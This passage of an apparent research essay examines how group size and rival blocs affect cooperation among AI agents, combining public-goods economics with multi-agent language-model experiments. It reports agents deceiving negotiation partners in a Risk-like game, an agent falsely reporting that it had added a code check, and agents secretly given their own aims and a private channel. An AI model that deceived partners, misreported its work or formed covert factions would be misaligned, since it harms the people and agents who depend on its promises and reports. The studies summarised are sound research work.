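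One set of runs with the French flag followed this pattern. Four agents lacked enough decisive evidence, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru. The model matches the experiment less closely than this example suggests. Pavlova and Tanaka chose some of its values because they gave a good qualitative match, and its accuracy peaks at 32 agents instead of 16.

Larger groups were also harder to correct. When the experimenters gave an eighth of the agents a piece that clearly identified the flag, average accuracy rose by 40% in groups of 8 but only by about 17% in groups of 128. Briefing a fixed share of an alliance's agents might therefore do less to end a disagreement as the alliance grows.

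Whether a split is worse than agreeing on a wrong answer depends on the decision. Groups of 4 united behind a wrong country in about three runs out of ten, and groups of 128 never did. If the alliance can wait, the agents in a divided group that have the right answer can still persuade the others later. If it has to act on one plan now, a split may be no better than an error. Larger groups do not always divide. City St George's describes experiments in which larger populations of agents converged on one word more predictably.

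### Carrying out what was agreed

Agents that have divided up a job still need to keep track of what the others are doing. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on programming tasks. Two agents each added a feature to their own copy of the same software. They exchanged messages while they worked but couldn't see each other's copies. The experimenters then merged the two versions and tested both features. The features were compatible, but they usually required changes to overlapping code.

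Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of one agent that built both features alone. Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines, but pairs that could talk succeeded no more often than pairs that could not. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines and still failed because they had not discussed what values their code should use.

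Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find out what went wrong. In 42%, an agent had clearly announced its plans, but its partner carried on as if that work would not exist. In 32%, an agent broke a commitment. One promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. The partner had no way to verify the report. The other 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

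A small additional test varied the number of agents on 46 tasks, which must have been easier than average. The success rate was 68.6% with two agents, 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent independently did its own part correctly 83% of the time, two agents would succeed 68.6% of the time and four agents 47%. If success instead required every pair of agents to be compatible, and each pair was compatible 68.6% of the time, four agents would succeed only 10% of the time, because they form six pairs. The actual 30% is between these two predictions, so adding agents reduced success more than their individual mistakes would explain, but less than the number of pairs would suggest. With so few tasks, this is only a rough indication.

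### The same difficulty in groups of people

Groups of people also find coordination harder as they grow. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, compared people and language models in a game for 2 to 17 players. Each player submits a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target within 15 rounds. The players cannot talk or see each other's numbers. In half the games, they learn after each round how far the total was from the target, and in the other half, only whether it was too high or too low.

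In the games with exact feedback, people needed 4.3 rounds on average in groups of two or three and 11.1 rounds in groups of 10 to 17, counting unsolved games as 15. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, one of the better models, averaged 5.0 rounds in the small groups and 12.0 in the large ones when it reasoned step by step. Under the same conditions, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 9.0 and 15.0, so its large groups never found the target.

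Overreaction causes larger errors in larger groups. If the total is 32 too high and each of 16 players subtracts 32, the total falls by 512. Each should subtract 2, or one player should subtract all 32 while the others keep their numbers. People came closer to the right correction, with their groups correcting about 77% of the error in a round on average, while the models corrected about 139% and overshot. In the larger groups, 19% of the people kept the same number for an entire game, which no model agent did, and this made the total easier for the others to control. People also improved from one game to the next, while the models mostly did not.

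Only four of the 18 sessions had 10 or more players, and the models were already dated by 2026. Still, the comparison suggests that part of the difficulty comes from the task, because people also struggled with it. The agents' habit of changing their answers every round adds to the difficulty. Maini and colleagues could reduce that habit by training a model to keep its number more often.

### One agent instead of many

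A bloc could avoid many of these problems by letting a single agent plan for everyone. The usual objection is that several agents reason better than one, but teams also tend to use more computing power. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same budget of "thinking tokens", the units of text a model produces while it reasons, to answer questions that required several facts in sequence. At every budget except the smallest, the single agent was the best or statistically no worse than the best.

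With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent did slightly better, answering 39.0% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 38.0% for agents that debated and 34.2% for a team that divided the question into parts. With only 100 tokens, debate led 37.0% to 29.0%, but that budget was too small for useful reasoning.

Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent knows about the question, and M the messages that team members derive from C and pass on. Then

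I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising C in a message can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. The theorem assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of C, which real models do not. When the experimenters corrupted the text of the questions heavily, well-organised teams did better than the single agent, according to The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*.

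A wider review, *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), supports this. It audited nine published studies and found that teams scored about 4 percentage points lower on average than single-model methods that had a similar budget or could answer several times and take the most common answer. Many of the advantages teams had shown over a single attempt disappeared in this comparison.

These studies compare a team with one agent, so they do not show that 16 agents do worse than 4. They also mostly give every agent the same question and information. In an alliance, each agent starts with information the others lack and often serves a different principal. Paliskara and colleagues found a wide gap between one agent and a team under this condition.

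Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that messages can add information when the evidence starts out divided, so a team should have its best chance on such tasks. He tested an open model on a task in which agents had to pool clues that each held separately. The debating agents scored below 25%, the score expected from guessing among the four options.

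## The case that larger blocs do as well or better

Olson's argument is about how much each member contributes, but a contest between blocs depends on how much each bloc contributes in total. A bloc of 16 can beat a bloc of 4 even if each of its members contributes less. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, worked out when this happens by adding a rival group to Olson's free-riding members. In their model, the outcome depends on whether members have to divide the prize and on how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome.

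They also pointed out that Olson's conclusion conflicts with the old political advice to divide and conquer. If small groups were always more effective, a ruler who split an opponent into several small groups would face stronger resistance.

### A contest between blocs of 4 and 16

Suppose the two alliances compete for control of a sea route. Each state's agent chooses how much effort to put in, and a bloc's chance of winning, p, is its effort divided by A, the total effort of both blocs. If one bloc puts in 30 units and the other 10, the first wins 75% of the time. Each member of the winning bloc receives a prize worth w, and the losers receive nothing.

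One more unit of effort raises a bloc's chance of winning by about (1−p)/A, which is worth (1−p)w/A to the agent that spends it. The agent keeps adding effort until this gain equals the cost of one more unit.

Let the prize be toll revenue of 16, which the winners divide equally, and let every unit of effort cost 1. An agent in the bloc of 4 stands to receive 4, and an agent in the bloc of 16 stands to receive 1. If p₄ and p₁₆ are the two blocs' chances of winning, the agents stop adding effort when

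4(1−p₄)/A = 1 and (1−p₁₆)/A = 1.

A is the same in both equations, so 4(1−p₄) = 1−p₁₆. One of the two blocs must win, so p₄ + p₁₆ = 1. Substituting gives 4p₁₆ = p₄, which means the small bloc wins 80% of the time.

If the prize is instead safe passage, every member of the winning bloc enjoys it in full, however many members there are. The agents in both blocs then have the same w, so the two equations are identical and each bloc wins half the time. The large bloc gains nothing from its size because a unit of effort is the same burden whoever supplies it.

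A larger bloc can supply the same effort at a lower total cost when each further unit costs an agent more than the last. Suppose that a units of effort cost an agent a²/2, so that each further unit costs about a. If four agents supply 16 units in total, the cost is 8 each, or 32 together. If sixteen agents supply the same 16 units, the cost is 0.5 each, or 8 together. When the winners divide the prize, this saving exactly offsets the smaller shares in the large bloc, and each bloc wins half the time. When every winner gets the full value of the prize, the large bloc wins two-thirds of the time.

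| Prize | Cost of effort | Chance that the bloc of 16 wins | Average effort per member, compared with the bloc of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | Linear | 20% | 1/16 |
| Undivided | Linear | 50% | 1/4 |
| Divided | Quadratic | 50% | 1/4 |
| Undivided | Quadratic | 67% | 1/2 |

In all four cases, members of the large bloc do less than members of the small one, as Olson expected. This makes the large bloc the weaker side only in the first case.

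Most real prizes combine a part that members divide with a part that each member enjoys in full. If the route brings 8 in tolls to divide and safe passage worth 1 to every member, an agent in the bloc of 4 stands to gain 3 and an agent in the bloc of 16 stands to gain 1.5. The large bloc then wins 33% of the time with linear costs and 59% with quadratic costs. Let α be the percentage by which the cost of a further unit of effort rises when effort rises by 1%, so that α is 0 for linear costs and 1 for quadratic costs. Esteban and Ray show that the larger bloc does at least as well if the undivided part makes up at least 1−α of what a member of the smaller bloc stands to gain. If costs rise faster than quadratically, the larger bloc has the better chance even when the winners divide everything. With cubic costs, the bloc of 16 would win a fully divided prize 61% of the time.

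A state choosing which alliance to join might still prefer the small one. Esteban and Ray prove that when the prize is fully divided, members of larger groups each end up with less, even if their group wins more often. With quadratic costs and 16 in tolls to divide, the two blocs win equally often, but a member of the bloc of 4 can expect about 1.9 after costs and a member of the bloc of 16 about 0.5. With an undivided prize, members of the large bloc are better off because they win more often and spend less.

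### Where the advantage comes from

Every member has the same cost curve in this model, so a bloc with four times as many members also has four times the capacity. Suppose instead that each of the 16 states is a quarter the size of a state in the small alliance and that its marginal cost of effort rises four times as fast. With quadratic costs, the large bloc's chance of winning then falls from 67% to 50% for an undivided prize and from 50% to 33% for a divided one. The larger bloc's advantage therefore comes from its greater resources, and dividing the same resources among more agents does not help in any of the four cases.

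Whether AI agents' costs rise steeply would depend on what they contribute. Esteban and Ray defend rising costs by pointing out that people have only 24 hours in a day and cannot borrow without limit. An agent that rents computing power at a fixed price has a nearly linear cost, but the cost of sending interceptors rises steeply, because the first few may be spare and sending the last few would leave the agent's own state's cities exposed.

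The model also assumes that all members of a bloc are alike. *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) argues that differences among members are another reason large groups can succeed. A larger group is more likely to include a "critical mass" of members with enough interest and resources to act. For example, if each state has a 10% chance of being willing and able to pay for a radar chain by itself, an alliance of 4 has a 34% chance of including at least one such state, and an alliance of 16 has an 81% chance. Oliver and Marwell limit this argument to goods whose cost does not rise much with the number of members who share them. If a radar chain for 16 states has to be four times as long, the large alliance needs a much richer volunteer.

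No experiment described here has tested this contest with AI agents. The four results follow from assuming that every agent calculates its best response correctly, and the language models in the coordination experiments often fell well short of that.

### Size and marginal return

If an experiment keeps the multiplier k fixed as a group grows, the marginal return falls, so the effect of size is mixed with the effect of the lower return. Isaac and Walker (1988) separated the two in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* by having people play a public goods game in groups of 4 and 10 with different marginal returns.

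Isaac and Walker's groups of 4 with a marginal return of 0.75 and groups of 10 with a marginal return of 0.30 both had a multiplier of 3. The larger groups, with their lower marginal return, free-rode more. When the marginal return was the same for both sizes, contributions did not differ significantly, and the groups of 10 contributed slightly more if anything.

Ten people is still a small group, so *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100. The 87 new experiments had 1,908 participants, most of whom played for extra credit in their economics courses. Each person received 50 tokens in each of ten rounds to divide between a private account and a group account.

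Groups of 40 and 100 contributed more on average than groups of 4 and 10 when the marginal return was 0.30, but size made no visible difference when it was 0.75. Many students in the course-credit experiments failed to enter a decision, and the software recorded a contribution of zero for them. In the groups of 100, this happened to between 35% and 45% of the students in each of the later rounds, yet the groups still contributed around 30–40% of their tokens. Three further experiments, in which groups of 40 played for cash within a single session, produced higher contributions than the course-credit version.

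An individual who cared only about their own earnings would have contributed nothing at any of these sizes. Large groups may have done well because they had more to gain. With a marginal return of 0.30, if everyone had contributed fully instead of nothing, each member would have earned an extra 10 cents a round in a group of 4 and $14.50 in a group of 100, in the experiment's own currency. AI agents might not respond to the size of the shared gain in the same way, since an agent instructed to maximise its own payoff should ignore it.

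Isaac and colleagues found no difference in contributions between marginal returns of 0.30 and 0.75 in groups of 40, but contributions were lower when they cut the return to 0.03. The marginal return is also 0.03 in a group of 64 when k is 2, the setting in which Willis and colleagues found that language-model agents contributed so little.

*Cooperation in Small Groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2013) compared groups of 4 and 8 and again found that the larger groups contributed more when the marginal return was low.

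### Why a larger group can help in one game and hurt in another

Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, found effects in both directions. They recruited Americans through Amazon's online labour market and had each play one of two games once, so nobody could react to others' earlier choices.

In the public goods game, each player had 10 cents and received half of the group's total contribution, so the marginal return was 0.5 in groups of 4 and in groups of 40. In the n-person prisoner's dilemma, played in groups of 2 or 11, a player could pay 10 cents to create a benefit of 30 cents for the other players to share.

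| | Public goods, n = 4 | Public goods, n = 40 | Prisoner's dilemma, n = 2 | Prisoner's dilemma, n = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the contributor on each cent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total benefit from each cent | 2 | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Gain per player if all cooperate instead of none | 10 cents | 190 cents | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| Observed cooperation | 39% of the money | 69% of the money | 41% of players | 26% of players |

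The games differ in whether the total benefit of cooperating grows with the group. In the public goods game, every member benefits from each contribution, so a contributed cent produces ten times as much total benefit in a group of 40 as in a group of 4. In the prisoner's dilemma, each cooperator provides a total of 30 cents regardless of group size. A single partner receives all of it, while in a group of 11 the other ten players get 3 cents each.

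A shrinking marginal return cannot explain the fall in cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because cooperators got nothing back from their own contribution at either group size. Martínez-Martínez and Normann also found that cooperation fell when they kept the payoffs the same across group sizes. The prisoner's dilemma evidence is weaker than the public goods result, though, because the groups of 11 were compared only with pairs, each condition had fewer than 80 people, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

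The ordinary public goods game cannot isolate the effect of group size. Each player's marginal return from a contribution is k/n, where k is the multiplier on contributions and n is the number of players, so adding players must change either k or the marginal return. Holding k fixed makes contributing less attractive to each member, which favours Olson's view. Holding the marginal return fixed increases the group's total gain from each contribution, which favours his critics.

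### What this means for experiments on AI agents

In their public goods game, Willis and colleagues kept the multiplier k at 2 for every group size, which favours small groups. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) does the same in the two prompts it prints for its own public goods game. The pot doubles whether the group has 5 members or 8, so the marginal return on a contribution falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

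*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how social norms emerge among language-model agents, varies marginal return and group size in separate checks. The group-size check found no significant sign that group size changed how the experimental conditions affected the gap between what agents perceive and what they do. The study therefore leaves open whether larger groups of agents would contribute less at the same marginal return.

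The choice between the two versions matters a great deal in theory. Under the grim-trigger rule, in which all cooperation ends after one failure to contribute, agents needed a discount factor of at least (n−k)/(k(n−1)). If the marginal return stays at 0.5, k is n/2 and this simplifies to 1/(n−1), which falls as the group grows. The table compares the two versions when each agent has a 1% chance per round of failing to contribute by accident:

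| Agents | Discount factor needed if k stays at 2 | Discount factor needed if the marginal return stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| 256 | none is high enough | 0.05 |

With a fixed marginal return, errors still end cooperation sooner in a large group, but each round of full cooperation is worth so much that even an impatient agent does better by contributing while cooperation lasts. Cooperation becomes unsustainable at about 640 agents, compared with 71 when k stays at 2.

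An air-defence alliance would have both kinds of good. If a state shares a radar warning, 16 allies can use it as easily as 4, so the total benefit grows with the alliance. An interceptor used to defend one city cannot defend another, so adding allies does not increase its total benefit. A large alliance might therefore share information well and still be short of interceptors.

Medium-sized groups may also coordinate best. *Group Size and Collective Action* examines 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas whose residents jointly monitor their community forests. Medium-sized villages were much more successful at providing monitoring than small or large ones. Because the study involves people with no rival bloc, it is weak evidence about the best number of AI agents, but it is a reason not to expect coordination to steadily improve or worsen as groups grow.

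### Larger populations that converge more predictably

Contributions are only half of the problem, and size can help with agreement too. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how groups settle on one of two words. They used the "naming game", which works as follows:

1. A program picks two agents at random from the population.
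2. Each agent chooses one of two words without seeing the other's choice.
3. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they do not.
4. Each agent sees what the other chose and remembers its last five interactions.

The agents are not told to reach agreement across the whole population or how large it is. A run counts as converged when at least 98% of recent pairs chose matching words.

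Flint and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a model from the Qwen family. Calling a model for every choice would have been too expensive in populations of thousands. But with two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 possible memories. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each memory, then used these probabilities to run the large simulations. The results agreed closely with direct runs of the models.

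As the population grew, the same word won more often. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of 3 settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of 10 in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in practically all of them. The size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for the Qwen model with "Black" and "White".

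A few chance matches at the start can decide which word wins in a small group, but in a large one they tend to cancel out, so even a slight tendency in the model decides the result. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 55% of the time gives a majority of heads in 57% of runs of 3 tosses, but in 99.9% of runs of 1,001.

These results seem to conflict with the critical group sizes beyond which De Marzo and colleagues' agents stopped agreeing. Those agents saw a list of everyone's choices, while the agents in the naming game met in pairs, earned points for matching and saw only their own recent history. Meeting in pairs doesn't ensure agreement, though. Pavlova and Tanaka's agents also talked in pairs, and their larger groups split more often because some members had evidence that kept them from changing their positions. Even in the naming game, large Llama populations failed to converge for two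 of the eleven word pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more".

### Why predictable agreement can still be bad

Agents in the naming game sometimes settled on a word that they individually disfavoured. Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" before they had any memory of earlier interactions, yet groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". This can happen when a model prefers one word with no history but switches more readily to the other after a few mismatches. Over a long run, the switching matters more than the first choice.

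Neither word was better in this game, so any agreement was a success, but air-defence plans differ in quality. If the way the agents switched between options favoured a poor plan, an alliance of 4 might avoid it by luck, while a sufficiently large alliance would choose it every time.

Predictability could also be a disadvantage for a bloc that has a rival. Flint and colleagues could forecast the choice of a large population from a table of one model's probabilities, so a rival bloc with access to the same model might be able to make a similar forecast. This would be difficult outside the laboratory, where agents have different information and instructions.

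For a bloc of 16, the evidence points less strongly in either direction. With many combinations of model and words, the outcome became fully predictable only at much larger sizes, and chance still influenced it at 16. All the agents in a population also ran the same model, whereas allies that buy from different companies would run different ones.

### Many agents searching at once

Size should help most when agents can divide the work and one agent's mistake does not damage the others' work. Anthropic's search for software flaws met both conditions. Its 45 agents shared a forum where they could divide the work and review each other's findings, and each agent had its own virtual machine. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

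The coordinated Claude Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, while agents that searched assigned parts of the code without communicating found 21. But the comparison is less lopsided than it looks, because the coordinated group used 27 million tokens, about four times the independent agents' 6.5 million, according to Anthropic. Roughly half of the 266 flaws were also outside the core directories in which the independent agents had to search.

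Within those directories, the coordinated group found around 5 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents around 3. Anthropic treats these rates as comparable. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so using both would find more than using either alone. The coordinated agents also built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

The experiment shows that 45 agents with one owner can work productively together, but not that 45 work better than 10, because Anthropic varied how freely the agents could communicate and choose where to look, and did not compare coordinated groups of different sizes.

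Extra agents add less to a search if they all look in the same place. If each agent has an independent 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, 4 agents find it 19% of the time and 45 agents find it 90% of the time. If they all follow the same line of thought, the chance stays at 5% however many there are. Anthropic found a strong tendency for agents to think alike in another experiment, where 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same moment gave their separate versions of a project the same name. A shared forum can reduce this duplication if the agents use it to choose different tasks.

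Larger groups had more trouble when the agents had to build on each other's work. Anthropic had groups of between 10 and 80 agents spend 12 hours creating a text-based fantasy game. The share of proposed changes that made it into the shared program fell as the groups grew, most steeply for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 group proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 group proposed 980, but these often conflicted, and the agents abandoned many of them.

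## Whether a rival holds a bloc together or splits it

An alliance that faces an enemy has more to lose from its own failures. An agent that holds back an interceptor in peacetime leaves its allies slightly less well defended, but if it does so during an attack, they may lose a city. On this reasoning, a rival should make agents contribute more and settle their differences sooner.

But a rival also gives members the option of changing sides or making a private deal with it. A state with that option can demand more from its allies and gives them a reason to distrust it. Distrust can do harm even when nobody defects. For example, language models agreed less often when their prompt warned them of traitors that did not exist.

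### Competition as a source of cohesion

*Experimentvorstellung*, a set of lecture slides by Dengler and Mahl, describes an experiment that Bornstein and Ben-Yossef published in 1994. Bornstein and Ben-Yossef put 90 male students into groups of three. Some groups played an intergroup prisoner's dilemma against another group, and others played a similar game with no rival. In the game against a rival, a player who contributed paid 5 shekels and got 3 back, whatever the others did.

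Players who faced a rival group paid in 1.8 times as often as players in one version without a rival and 2.3 times as often as players in another version with higher payoffs. Dengler and Mahl suggest that players identified with their group and wanted to beat the other one. An AI agent may not have either motive unless its principal supplies it.

The effect may also wear off. In *Experimental study of repeated team-games*, Bornstein, Winter and Goren had people play both kinds of game for 40 rounds. Players with a rival group cooperated more at first, but cooperation fell over time and the difference disappeared. This fits the idea that players gradually learned how much contributing cost them. An AI agent that works out the payoffs before the first round might never show the early increase.

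Competition had a more lasting effect on agreement. Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002), in *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination*, used a game in which nobody gains by free-riding. Each of seven group members picks a whole number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort, and earns

60 + 20·(lowest number in the group) − 10·(own number).

Each player earns 130 if everyone picks 7, but only 70 if everyone picks 1. A player who picks 7 while someone else picks 1 earns only 10, so each player does best by matching the lowest number in the group, but nobody knows in advance what that will be.

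Students at Pompeu Fabra University played ten rounds under one of four sets of rules. The first choices were much the same under all of them, averaging between 5.5 and 5.7, and then they diverged:

| Rules | Average choice over all rounds | Average choice in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the group with the higher minimum is paid | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Both groups are paid and the winners get a bonus | 4.5 | 4.0 |
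| No competition, but players see the other group's minimum | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| No competition and no information | 3.6 | 2.6 |

Knowing how the other group was doing made no difference by itself. Competition mattered when money depended on it, most clearly under winner-takes-all, where the losers got nothing. That rule also removed the safe choice. Without competition, a player who picks 1 is sure of 70, but under winner-takes-all the same choice earns 35 if the groups tie and nothing if the player's group loses. The bonus kept the safe choice, and its effect was statistically weaker. Losing groups also had little reason for caution when they were already earning nothing, and they raised their minimum in the next round 51% of the time.

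The groups were always the same size. In a contest that depends on the least committed member, adding members lowers a bloc's chances. If each agent independently makes a full effort 95% of the time, all 4 agents in a small bloc do so in 81% of rounds, but all 16 agents in a large bloc do so in only 44%. An air-defence network is partly like this, because an attacker can look for the weakest sector.

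### A rival or just a target

Jordan, Jordan and Rand (2017), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, doubted that competition itself was responsible for such results. A contest usually gives a group a prize if its contributions pass a threshold set by the other group. They separated the effect of the threshold from that of competition in four online studies with 2,828 people.

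People in groups of ten each received 30 cents and decided once how much to pay into a pot that doubled. With no prize, people paid in 52% of their money. When the group that contributed more won an extra 10 cents per member, people paid in 65%. When a group could win the same prize by beating an earlier group's contribution, and the earlier group lost nothing, people paid in 70%. The difference between 65% and 70% could be due to chance.

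A second study replaced the rival group with a randomly drawn target. People contributed 71% of their money, compared with 72% when they faced a rival and 54% in the ordinary game. The same pattern appeared when the prize was only symbolic.

Self-interest can explain little of this. Someone who pays in all 30 cents gets 6 back from the pot, giving up 24 for a prize worth at most 10 to them. People seem to have responded to having a goal, and agents that only maximise their own payoff might not. An alliance of agents that do respond could set its own contribution target and get much of the benefit of a rival without having one. But each person in these studies decided only once, so the studies don't show whether a target keeps working any longer than a rival does.

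### Teams of language models

The closest test with AI agents is in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*. It used three small open models, Qwen3 14B, Phi-4 Reasoning and Cogito 14B, and every agent in a tournament ran the same model. Six agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. Each agent got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the cooperator got 0. The prompts called the choices "action a" and "action b" so that the words would not influence the models.

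The tournament had three versions, each run five times per model. In one, everyone played everyone else and there were no teams. In another, the agents formed two teams of three and played only against the other team. The combined version kept the teams but had agents play against teammates as well as rivals. The table gives the share of choices that were cooperative:

| Model | No teams | Rivals only | Teammates and rivals |
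|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined version, mainly because they cooperated with their teammates. Cogito did not follow the pattern, and it also did worse on questions that tested whether it understood the game.

The instructions changed along with the tournament, so the result is hard to attribute to the rival. Agents without teams were told to get the highest personal score, agents that played only rivals were told to get the highest group score, and agents in the combined version were told to do both. An agent told to raise its group's score has a reason to cooperate with a teammate even without a rival, because the pair earns 6 points if both cooperate and 5 if one exploits the other. To isolate the rival's effect, the experiment would have needed teams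 with a group goal and no rival.

Similar doubts apply to the agents' first moves, which they made without knowing who the opponent was. Phi-4 cooperated on 43% of first moves in the combined version and 29% in each of the others. But two in five opponents in the combined version were teammates, compared with none in the other versions, which gave agents in the combined version more reason to cooperate on the first move.

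### Why a winning coalition may shed members

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker gave a reason to expect the opposite effect. He argued that when players compete for a fixed prize and know what it takes to win, they form coalitions just large enough to win, because each additional member leaves less of the prize for the others.

Suppose five states compete for revenue of 60, any three of them can secure it, and the winners share it equally. Each member gets 20 in a coalition of three, 15 in a coalition of four, and 12 in a coalition of all five. Any three members of a coalition of four can therefore gain 5 each by expelling the fourth. Any of the four could be the one expelled, so each has a reason to look for partners before the others do.

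Shrinking to three members does not make the coalition stable either, because whatever deal the three reach, the other two states can tempt one of them away. The two excluded states have nothing, so they can offer one member 24 and keep 18 each. If it accepts, its two former allies are left with nothing and can make a better offer in turn.

For the alliances of 16 and 4, suppose that any 11 of the 20 states can control a sea route and collect 16 in tolls. The large alliance has five more members than it needs. If all 16 stay and split the tolls equally, each receives 1. If 11 of them expel the other five, each of the 11 receives about 1.45.

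This result holds only if the prize is fixed, the members divide it and a smaller coalition is just as sure to win. If the outcome is uncertain, a fourth state is worth keeping when it raises the coalition's chance of winning by more than a third, for example from 60% to over 80%. Riker expected larger coalitions where players lacked information. If every winner enjoys the full prize, as with safe passage, expelling an ally gains nothing and loses its resources. Whether members divide the prize or each enjoy all of it decided which bloc would win the four contests between blocs of 4 and 16, and it also affects whether the larger bloc would stay together.

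### Alliances between learning agents

Riker's players readily form an alliance once they see that it pays, but early experiments with AI agents suggested that forming one was itself difficult. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) studied games with three or more players in which one player's gain is always someone else's loss. Two players can often do better by allying against a third, but each would do better still by taking its ally's help and giving none in return. Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma, and it occurred in 54% of the 1,000 simple three-player games they generated at random.

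The main example was the Gifting game. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player gives one of its own chips to another player or throws it away. When no starting chips are left, the player who has received the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for first share it.

If all three players throw their chips away, they tie and each get a third of the prize. If two players give each other all their chips, they each get half and the third gets nothing. But a player who accepts five chips and throws its own away wins the whole prize.

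Hughes and colleagues trained three agents by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. All three soon learned to throw away every chip. When the experimenters replaced one of them with a program that copied whatever the first agent did, the first agent learned to give, because the program returned every gift. The agents could benefit from a partner that reliably reciprocated, but they could not learn to reciprocate reliably with each other.

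The experimenters then let the agents make contracts. On every turn, each agent could name a partner, the action it wanted from that partner and the action it promised in return. If two offers matched, the software forced both agents to keep their promises. When only two of the three agents could make contracts, those two now regularly shared the prize and left the third with nothing. When all three could make contracts, they threw away fewer chips and competed to be in the winning pair.

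A less forceful version let agents break a contract but fined them 1 if they did not keep their promise within six turns. At first this failed, because untrained agents broke so many contracts that they learned never to sign one. Hughes and colleagues fixed this by making agents propose randomly chosen contracts at least half the time during training. The agents then learned to keep their promises and form pairs, though they gave away fewer chips than under binding contracts.

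Contracts led two of the three players to form a coalition at the expense of the third, as Riker's argument would predict. A rule that makes promises credible helps whichever coalition forms, and within a large bloc that could be a faction. Hughes and colleagues allowed contracts only between two agents and pointed out that the number of possible alliances grows exponentially with the number of agents. Four agents can form 11 different groups of two or more, and 16 agents can form 65,519.

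### Deals that language models make and break

The agents of 2020 were small networks that started with no language and no concept of an alliance. But language models make deals readily. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a game based on the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret objective to control two particular regions. The first to do so wins alone. Players see only the territories they own or border.

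Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with one opponent. The two can share information, send each other troops or promise not to attack each other, but nothing enforces their agreements. O'Neill and colleagues ran more than 1,100 games with six models from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families, including 82 in which three AI agents played against a person.

In one game, the agent playing Yellow allied with both Blue and Green and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue betrayed Yellow midway through. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, used its troops for several more turns and then betrayed it to win.

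In the games played only by AI agents:

- The agents reached a deal in 94% of their conversations.
- They carried out 70% of what they promised. People did so 65% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference.
- In 20% of conversations, the agent deceived its partner, according to a model that compared its messages with its private reasoning. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest agent, the figure was 31%.

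An agent won 22% of its games when it could negotiate and 12% when it could not. An agent told to stick with one partner kept 77% of its promises and seldom lied, but it won 17% of its games, and the drop from 22% could be chance. An agent told to use deception when necessary kept 62% of its promises and won 33% of its games.

The rewards for deception may be lower in a real alliance. Only one agent at a time was told to deceive, and the others kept accepting its offers. States that deal with each other for years would have more chances to stop trusting a liar. The game also has a single winner, so every alliance has to end in betrayal or defeat, whereas the members of an air-defence bloc can all be safe. The results are more relevant to a bloc whose members expect to fight over the spoils, or to one whose rival offers private deals.

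### Factions inside a cooperative group

A rival could weaken a bloc by persuading a few well-placed agents to work for another aim, without winning over a whole state. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies what such a faction can do inside a group that is supposed to cooperate. In one of its simulations, agents run hospital departments and arrange patient transfers, while another agent, the provisioner, controls the shared resources. The experimenters told some of the agents to pursue an aim of their own and gave them a private channel.

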